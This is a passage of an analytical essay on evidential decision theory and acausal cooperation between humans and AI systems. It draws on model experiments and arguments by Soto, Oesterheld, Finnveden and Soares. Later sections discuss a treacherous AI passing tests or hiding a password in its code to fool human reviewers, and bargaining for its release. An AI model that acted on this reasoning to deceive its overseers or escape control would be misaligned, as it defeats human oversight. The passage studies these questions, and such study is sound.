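Even if everyone accepted EDT, they could disagree about how closely their choices were linked. Kundu and colleagues, for example, told nine models how similar the other player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers for each score. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and they reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of its answers, and never cooperated at higher scores.

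Many of the models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice they did. They then had to guess what it would do in the remaining cases. They usually assumed it would defect, as a player with no link to them would, but in a few cases they assumed it would do the opposite of whatever they did. With the payoffs used so far and a similarity score of 60%, these two assumptions lead to different choices.

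| If the choices aren't linked, the other player | Other cooperates if I cooperate | Other cooperates if I defect | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 60% | 0% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Does the opposite | 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.8 |

An agent that makes the first assumption cooperates above 50% similarity, and one that makes the second cooperates only above 75%. If they met at 60%, the first would lose 1 and the second would gain 2, although both followed EDT and had been given the same number. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were only random noise. When models judged similarity for themselves by reading each other's reasoning, they consistently rated themselves as highly similar to each other.

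A long record of games between similar players could show which assumption was right. Martín Soto, who researches the theory of rational agents, argues that such evidence cannot settle some disagreements of this kind. In his example, Alice and Bob can read each other's source code, but the programs are too complex for either to work out exactly what the other will do. Each relies on rules of thumb learned from predicting mathematics and other programs. If Alice's rules suggest that the two programs are likely to give the same output, she has an evidential reason to cooperate.

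Soto separates two kinds of question that these rules have to answer. Some are about facts, such as whether a theorem is true or what a program outputs. An agent that gets these wrong will eventually find out, so powerful agents should come to agree on them. Others are about what one agent would do if another did something it never does. Nothing checks those answers, so two agents can be equally good at predicting everything that happens and still disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

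Suppose Alice has always defected, and Bob has cooperated in 1% of their games. Using her rules of thumb, Alice estimates a 30% chance that Bob would cooperate if she did. Carol has seen the same record, but her rules lead her to estimate 90%. For Alice the correlation gap is 0.29 (0.30 − 0.01), so she keeps defecting. In her place, Carol would see a gap of 0.89 and cooperate. Both sets of rules fit the record equally well, and as long as Alice defects, no new game can show which estimate is right.

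Soto describes how this could ruin a deal that both sides want. Alice considers a commitment that she hopes will encourage Bob to cooperate, but she concludes from her rules that he would react badly, so she drops the idea. Bob had expected the commitment and would have cooperated. They miss out on the gains, and neither gets any evidence of a mistake.

Alice could occasionally cooperate at random to see what happens. If Bob sees her move and can respond, this might reveal his willingness to cooperate, though it can also upset an arrangement that already works. It helps less when they choose simultaneously, because a random move doesn't come from the reasoning she shares with Bob. She therefore learns little from his choice about what he would have done if she had reasoned her way to cooperating. Alice could also promise to cooperate if Bob says a certain word, but this is useful only if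 his rules of thumb lead him to expect that she would keep the promise.

If Alice and Bob both adopted a proof-based program such as FairBot, much of the guesswork would go away. But before Alice rewrites herself, she has to estimate how Bob would respond to her new program, which is the same kind of question.

Soto partly accepts the best reply to his argument, which is that the rules that predict real mathematics well may also be the right ones for working out what would happen otherwise. Agents that need good predictions could then end up with similar rules for both. Any capable agent will learn that a near-copy is likely to do what it does. Soto is mildly optimistic that this extends to more complicated cases. He puts the chance that superintelligences would fail to coordinate because of the problem he raises at only 20%, assuming that coordinating is all they want. The reply is less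 reassuring for a superintelligence and a human, who are far from being near-copies. The superintelligence would have to estimate what the human would do if it chose differently, and its rules of thumb for that question might have little in common with hers.

### Correlation with those who share one's values

Another question is whose choices an agent's own choice is evidence about. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) gives humans or early AI systems practical guidance, and thinks the same is probably true for advanced superintelligences. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

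A simple calculation, separate from DiGiovanni's own model, shows why this would matter. ECL asks an agent to pursue a compromise between many agents' values instead of only its own. Suppose two value systems have a million followers each, and each follower who compromises gives up 1 unit by their own values and provides 2 units to the other system. If one follower's decision to compromise makes all the others one percentage point more likely to do so, she can expect about 10,000 more followers of each system to compromise. Her values would gain about 20,000 units from the other system's followers and lose about 10,000 from her own system's, for a net gain of about 10,000 units.

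Now suppose her decision makes the followers of the other system only 0.1 percentage points more likely to compromise. Their help brings her values 2,000 units, while the people on her own side still give up 10,000. Her values would do better if everyone like her pursued them directly. With equally large groups, compromise benefits her values only if her correlation gap with the other side, divided by her gap with her own side, exceeds *c*/*b*, the value a helper gives up divided by the value the other side gains, which is 1/2 here.

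The two gaps might differ because of how agents come to decide alike. To decide alike about something as unusual as ECL, two agents probably need similar decision theories, evidence and ways of weighing it. Whatever gave them these similarities, such as a common culture or upbringing, may well have given them similar values too. In the same way, two animals that look and behave almost identically usually have a recent common ancestor, because separate evolution rarely produces such close resemblance.

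Supporters of ECL can reply that the argument for compromise doesn't mention any particular values, so an agent who wants paperclips and one who wants happy people can both follow it. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accordingly treats common rationality as a source of correlation. If each compromise gave the other side 100 times what the compromiser gave up, compromise could be worthwhile even if the gap with people who have different values were only a hundredth of the gap with people who share them.

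This reply works best for the decision whether to accept the argument. The two agents then have to choose how to act on it, and for that each needs to know what the other values and how much weight to give those values. Small differences in evidence or method could lead them to different compromises, and each might give up something without benefiting the other. An agent could reduce this risk by choosing actions that help many value systems, such as making future AI systems more cooperative in general.

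AI systems trained on human text may be an exception to the animal comparison. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right, such a system could learn much about how people reason without adopting their values. Its choices might then be correlated with those of people whose goals it doesn't share, as ECL requires. But that correlation would come partly from inherited methods of reasoning, which the system might revise on reflection.

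## Which humans, if any, would compute the same answer

If a superintelligence kept some human methods of reasoning, its choices could correlate with those of some humans, but people decide in very different ways. Some cooperate because their parents raised them to, and a few because they have read Hofstadter and accept his argument that people who reason alike will make the same choice. A company's board or a government office may decide whether to release an AI system, in which case no single person does the reasoning.

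These differences matter most if the system doesn't care enough about people to cooperate with them anyway.

### People who cooperate from habit

Many people tip in towns they will never visit again, without having worked out a policy on tipping. An AI system trained on their writing may start with similar habits, and while it has them, its choices are evidence about theirs. If it later drops those habits and cooperates for some reason of its own, its choices are no longer evidence about theirs, even if it still acts as they do.

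Oesterheld uses two injuries to illustrate why the reasons for an action matter. Anna hurts her right arm and uses her left hand to bandage it. A few days later, Bob hurts his left arm. Anna was trying to stop the bleeding, so we wouldn't expect Bob to copy her movements and bandage his healthy right arm. Likewise, if someone cooperates to avoid feeling guilty, that gives us no evidence about whether a system that feels no guilt would cooperate.

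Habitual cooperators and a reflective system therefore have a common source and may act the same way, but they don't reason the same way. To a selfish system, habitual cooperators are no different from the rock marked "cooperate", because they cooperate whatever the system does.

### People who might accept the superrational argument

In 1983 Hofstadter put his 20-player game to friends and colleagues. He expected most of them to see that they would all reason alike, and so to cooperate. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector received $43 and each cooperator $15. If all 20 had cooperated, each would have received $57.

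Hofstadter was also unhappy with the cooperators, who he thought had chosen "for the wrong reasons". The philosopher Dan Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin.

Scott Buresh, who defected, came closer to Hofstadter's way of thinking. He assumed that everybody went through his own mental process, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and correctly predicted six or seven cooperators. But he then treated their choices as fixed and worked out that defecting would earn him about three times as much as cooperating. He had used his inclinations as evidence of what the others would do, but he didn't treat his final decision as evidence too.

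Suppose some of the other 19 players choose exactly as a given player does, and the rest cooperate 30% of the time regardless. With Hofstadter's payoffs, she earns more by cooperating only if more than about 39% of the others, meaning at least eight, choose as she does. Hofstadter quotes nobody who cooperated because of his argument, so a superrational player in that group would probably have earned less by cooperating than by defecting. But twenty friends are a tiny sample, and Hofstadter later wished his letter had stressed how rational the players were.

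Hofstadter got a larger response from a lottery for readers of *Scientific American*. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, and readers could claim as many entries as they liked on one postcard. Hofstadter guessed that about 10,000 people had thought seriously about it. The best plan for them all to follow was to roll an imaginary die with 6,667 sides and enter once if a particular face came up. He could then have expected one or two postcards, and the prize would have averaged nearly $520,000. Instead, over 2,000 people entered. Fourteen of them asked for a googolplex of entries, a number so large that a single such request reduced the prize to effectively nothing. A few readers wrote to say that they had rolled a die and stayed out. Others may have done the same without writing, so we can't know from the lottery how many people reasoned superrationally, only that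 a great many didn't.

Laboratory experiments are a little more encouraging. Oesterheld cites Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky's version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which players sometimes learned their partner's choice before making their own. Players cooperated 3% of the time when they knew their partner had defected, 16% when they knew their partner had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. The same people played under all three conditions, so in at least 18% of cases a player cooperated without knowing the partner's choice but defected both when told the partner had cooperated and when told the partner had defected.

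An evidential reasoner would also cooperate less once she knew her partner's move, because her choice would then be no evidence about it. Kindness doesn't explain the pattern, since kind players should be most willing to cooperate with a partner who has cooperated. But the standard explanation is that the players were irrational. Oesterheld leans towards thinking that people have no strong superrational intuitions in everyday life, and concludes that those who take superrationality seriously are not closely correlated with the average person.

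### People facing an AI predictor

An experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, March 2026) comes closer to the case of a human dealing with an AI system. Participants played a small version of Newcomb's problem. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Other participants played with a random device in place of the AI. In a third study, participants read stories with the same structure about job interviews, phone contracts and freelance work.

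| Study | Took one box, AI predictor | Took one box, comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Robot image or spinning wheel | 41% | 26% |
| "AI system" or random generator | 45% | 15.3% |
| Chatbot or trial draws from a random generator | 42% | 15.3% |
| Stories with an AI predictor or none | 26.7% | 10.6% |

When the predictor in the stories was a human expert, 36.6% of participants took one box, so the effect isn't special to AI. Those who took one box often cited the prediction to explain their choice, while those who took both more often described their choice as independent of it. Naito and Shirado infer that an AI predictor moved people towards evidential reasoning.

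But the participants' own estimates don't fit a careful evidential calculation. With these payoffs, taking one box is better on evidential grounds only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, the expected payoff is $1.86 for taking one box and $2.14 for taking both. Some individuals must have given higher figures, but those who took one box didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who took both did. The one-boxers may have felt that their choice and the prediction were connected without working out whether the connection was strong enough to justify taking one box.

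More importantly, the AI made no real predictions. In the first study, the program always put $3 in Box B, so everyone who took only that box gave up a dollar. In part of the second, a chatbot asked participants eight personal questions and then said it knew what they would do next, but this made them no more likely to take one box. A fourth study repeated the game for five rounds. When the program's supposed prediction was two boxes every time, 30.6% of participants still took one box in the last round, twice the rate with the random generator.

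These people responded to the belief that an AI had predicted them. They would presumably have done the same whether the AI really could predict them or was lying about it. Their reasoning resembled an evidential agent's, but their choices didn't depend on what the AI had done.

### Whom a superrational agent has reason to help

According to Oesterheld, an agent gains superrationally only by helping other superrational cooperators. If such agents help only each other instead of everyone, none of them loses anything, because they all qualify for help, and they keep the resources they would have used on everyone else. An even narrower rule would be risky, because an agent that looks for a rule favouring its own kind has to expect similar agents to do the same, and it may not qualify for help under their rules.

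This excludes most people, including many philosophers. Oesterheld gives the example of Alice, who follows causal decision theory and would defect even against her own copy. He still cares about Alice's welfare, as he does about that of young children and animals, but he regards this as part of his morality, which superrationality doesn't replace. A system without that concern would lack this moral reason to help her.

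People who would compute the same answer needn't be able to return the favour. Oesterheld imagines a powerful civilisation that discovers a primitive one and could easily destroy it for its resources. The leader doesn't know whether a still more powerful civilisation will one day find hers. If leaders in this position think alike, sparing the weaker civilisation is evidence that a stronger one would spare her own. Suppose she gives up 1 unit of value by sparing it, being spared is worth 10, and there is a 30% chance of meeting a stronger civilisation. If her choosing mercy raises the probability that the stronger civilisation would do the same by 50 percentage points, her expected gain is 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5, which is more than the 1 she gives up.

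A superintelligence could reason about humanity in the same way. But if it learned it was the strongest agent around, it would lose this reason for mercy, unless it had committed itself earlier. If it applied Oesterheld's rule to individuals, it would spare only the few who reason superrationally.

### Decision theorists who apply an explicit rule

A decision theorist who has written down her rule might match an AI system better, since both could be using exactly the same equation. But if that equation comes from causal decision theory, which most specialists favour, both will defect in a prisoner's dilemma, so computing the same answer helps neither of them.

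If a woman and an AI system both use evidential decision theory (EDT), they still need to estimate how strongly each one's choice is evidence about the other's, and their estimates may differ. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* works out when two such parties can both expect to gain from a deal. Let *c*₁ be how much more likely she thinks the AI is to keep its side if she keeps hers, and let *c*₂ be how much more likely the AI thinks she is to keep her side if it keeps its own. The AI gains *g*₁ for each unit she gives up, and she gains *g*₂ for each unit the AI gives up.

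Suppose the deal requires her to give up 1 unit and the AI to give up *k*. She expects to gain if *c*₁*kg*₂ > 1, and the AI expects to gain if *c*₂*g*₁ > *k*. Some value of *k* satisfies both conditions exactly when

*c*₁ × *c*₂ × *g*₁ × *g*₂ > 1.

If she puts *c*₁ at 0.5 and the AI puts *c*₂ at 0.01, the product of *g*₁ and *g*₂ has to exceed 200. If both are 10, meaning 10 units of benefit for each unit given up, the product is only 100. If both are 15, it is 225, and the AI could give up 0.14 units for each of hers. If the AI thinks that its choice tells it nothing about hers, *c*₂ is zero and no deal works, however large the benefits.

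Finnveden doubts that the decisions of humans and misaligned AI systems are strongly linked. He thinks our decisions are less likely to be evidence about what distant misaligned AIs do than about what evolved aliens do, because the AIs probably have minds less like ours and probably face different decisions. He would be surprised if evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) gave the values of random AIs more than half the weight of our own. Oesterheld shares this doubt but still concludes that people should try to cooperate superrationally with AIs. Training on human text might strengthen the link, since a language model may have been trained on the same decision theory that our theorist has read.

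A person who expects most AIs to use EDT, and few humans to, might even think that her choice is stronger evidence about the average AI than about the average human. Finnveden points out that the AIs would then have reason to doubt that their choices are much evidence about humans. In the formula, the belief that makes *c*₁ large also makes *c*₂ small. She could therefore be confident, and even correct, that her choice is evidence about what an AI will do, while the AI is right to ignore her.

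### A mixed population

An AI system that deals with people in general will meet some who reason as it does and many who don't. Let *s* be the share whose choice always matches the AI's, and suppose the rest cooperate at a fixed rate whatever the AI does. If the AI switches from defecting to cooperating, only the matching share switches too, so the correlation gap is *s*.

When *s* is 0.3, the AI defects if the benefit of cooperation is twice its cost, because the gap would have to exceed 0.5 for it to cooperate. It cooperates if the benefit is ten times the cost, because the gap then only has to exceed 0.1. The table shows the AI's choices and average payoffs if cooperating costs 1 and the other 70% of people cooperate 40% of the time.

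| Benefit | AI can't tell the groups apart | AI can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Defects against everyone, averages 0.56 | Cooperates with the 30% only, averages 0.86 |
| 10 | Cooperates with everyone, averages 4.8 | Cooperates with the 30% only, averages 5.5 |

When the benefit is 10, the majority is better off if the AI can't tell the two groups apart. The AI then cooperates with everyone, because anyone might reason as it does. Once it can tell them apart, it defects against the 70% who reason differently and saves the cost of cooperating with them. When the benefit is only 2, the like-minded minority gains from being recognised, because the AI would otherwise defect against them too.

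An imperfect test is enough for the AI to cooperate selectively. If the test classifies 90% of each group correctly, a person who passes has a 79% chance of being like-minded, and a person who fails has a 4.5% chance. When the benefit is 10 times the cost, the AI now defects against everyone who fails, including a tenth of the like-minded people. It would cooperate with those who fail only if the benefit were more than 22 times the cost.

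Soares describes a way to build such a test into the AI's mind. The AI hides a password in an obscure part of its code and cooperates only with those who can read the code well enough to find it. Another superintelligence passes at once, but human reviewers fail because they see a few parts they don't understand and decide that the rest looks trustworthy.

A share of 0.3 is probably too high. In Naito and Shirado's second study, the AI label raised one-boxing by 27 to 30 percentage points, but feeling connected to a predictor falls far short of reasoning as a superintelligence does. The calculation also assumes that the AI can recognise how someone reasons without knowing what she has chosen. If it knows her choice, the gap for an evidential reasoner is zero even with a like-minded person.

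### Whether the choice depends on this particular AI

Soares sets a stricter condition than similarity. He accepts that people who see the code of many AI systems might well approve the trustworthy ones more often, but each system has to consider whether these people would have decided differently if its own code led to betrayal. Suppose that reviewers approve systems with tidy documentation, and that honest systems tend to have tidier documentation. The reviewers will do better than chance, yet a treacherous system with tidy documentation would gain nothing by becoming honest.

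The condition suits a system that uses functional decision theory, but an evidential system can have a reason to cooperate without it. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (ECL) notes that parties to an ordinary acausal trade, a deal based on predicting each other without contact, usually want to verify that the other side is cooperating, whereas ECL doesn't require this. A reviewer's choice could still be correlated with the system's even if she had never seen its code. This correlation helps her only while the system knows little about her, and Soares expects it to find out a great deal.

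Soares suggests that the system could reduce the probability that her choice depended on its own to one part in 10²⁴. That would require about 80 coin tosses' worth of evidence. The system could scan her brain, for example, or see where she had failed to look. But the pieces of evidence have to be independent. If there is one chance in a billion that the same flaw undermines all of them, the system can't get the probability of dependence much below one in a billion, which is about 10¹⁵ times as large as Soares's figure. To be as certain as he suggests, it would need to be almost as certain about its own methods.

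He therefore seems too confident in his number, but his conclusion could hold without it. At such tiny probabilities, a system that wants paperclips has many other unlikely bets to consider, and some may offer more paperclips in exchange for a star system. It also has to allow for dependence in the wrong direction, since a suspicious reviewer might treat signs of honesty as a trick and release only systems that lacked them.

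If people want more than a star system, the AI needs much less certainty to refuse. Suppose it has promised them a share *f* of the universe in return for its release. Let *p* be the chance of release if it will keep the promise and *q* the chance if it won't. It gives up the share only if they release it, so keeping the promise is better when *p*(1 − *f*) > *q*. If it promised half the universe, keeping the promise would have to more than double the chance of release.

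Human reviewers could get a share of the universe without being infallible. Suppose half of all review teams release any system, 40% release none, and 10% release only systems that will keep their promise. Then *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.5, so a system that doesn't know which kind of team it faces would keep a promise of up to a sixth of the universe. If it can identify the team before settling its policy, it has a reason to be honest only with teams of the third kind. As in the mixed population, most of the humans were relying on the system not knowing which kind they were.

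### Institutions, published procedures and AI advice

Soares also doubts that anyone who reasons carefully will make the decision. He expects a bureaucratic process to release the system because a competitor is close behind. This would weaken the link, but institutions can also strengthen such links.

Suppose a nine-member board decides by majority vote whether to release an AI system. Three members reason as the AI does, and vote for release only if it would keep its promise. The other six vote independently of the AI and of each other. If each of the six is 50% likely to vote for release, the board releases an honest system 89% of the time and a treacherous one 11% of the time. The gap is 78 percentage points, even though only a third of the members reason like the AI, because their three votes often decide the result. If fear of competitors makes each of the other six 90% likely to vote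 for release, the board almost always releases an honest system, but it also releases a treacherous one 89% of the time. The gap falls to 11 points. Soares's objection is therefore strong when the pressure to release is strong, but it doesn't hold for institutions in general.

An institution can also publish a procedure and bind itself to follow it, which makes its behaviour easy for an AI system to predict. This is useful only if the decision to release a system depends on what the system would do after its release. Such a rule would satisfy Soares, but somebody would have to know how to check what the system would do. A rule that releases any system after six months without a failed test rewards passing tests, which a treacherous system may be able to do.

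He argues that people who could verify that a hostile system would carry out its promise wouldn't need a deal, because they could more easily build a system that helped them unconditionally. The argument is convincing when the promise is to do good with half the universe, because they would have to confirm that the system understood "good" as they did. It is less convincing for a narrow promise, such as a fixed payment, though even then they would have to rule out a hidden part of the system that would later cancel the payment.

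People who act on an AI's advice bring its reasoning into their own choices. Finnveden counts "decide what to do using algorithm Y" as an action, so following an adviser's recommendation could be the human counterpart of an AI following its own policy. Suppose a woman has an AI adviser that works for her and reasons much like the AI system she is dealing with, and the gap between the two AIs is 0.9. If she follows the adviser 80% of the time and otherwise decides independently, the gap between her and the system is 0.72, which is enough to cooperate in the usual game.

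The adviser has to be on her side. If she consults a copy of the system, it could tell her to cooperate while planning to defect. People may not be very careful about which adviser they trust. In Naito and Shirado's experiment, which involved no advice, many participants gave up a sure dollar to an AI they knew nothing about.

### Humans after long reflection or enhancement

With more time or better minds, people might correct their mistakes and reach the same conclusion as a superintelligence. Finnveden expects future actors to be better placed than we are to act on ECL, because they will know more about what distant agents value and will face real decisions about how to use the universe. Oesterheld prioritizes ensuring that our smarter descendants cooperate superrationally.

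People who have reflected for a thousand years don't exist yet, so an AI system that deals with humans in the near future will deal with us. Someone could try to act today as she would after a thousand years of thought, but she would have to guess what she would then do. If she has a 60% chance of guessing correctly between cooperating and defecting, and her future self would certainly agree with the AI, the gap between the AI's chance of cooperating if she cooperates and its chance if she defects is only 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Her future self might also disagree with the AI, since reflection that starts from different standards can reach different conclusions.

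A system that has already taken control may never meet these reflective humans. It could still take them into account if it honoured a deal from before anyone knew who would end up in control, and if it expected that they would have honoured the deal had they taken control instead. It would then have to predict what they would have done with power by looking at people who had barely begun to reflect.

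There is a further problem if the AI system itself enhances the human. Soares imagines a person asking a paperclip maximiser to make her smarter and then ask her again what she wants. She would need to specify which of the many ways to make her smarter preserve her values. The system could easily produce a mind that agreed with it about everything, but she would have little reason to regard that mind as her own.

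An enhanced person who kept her own values might not need to reason like the system. If she could read its mind well enough to refuse whenever it was going to betray her, her choice would depend on its choice in the way Soares requires.
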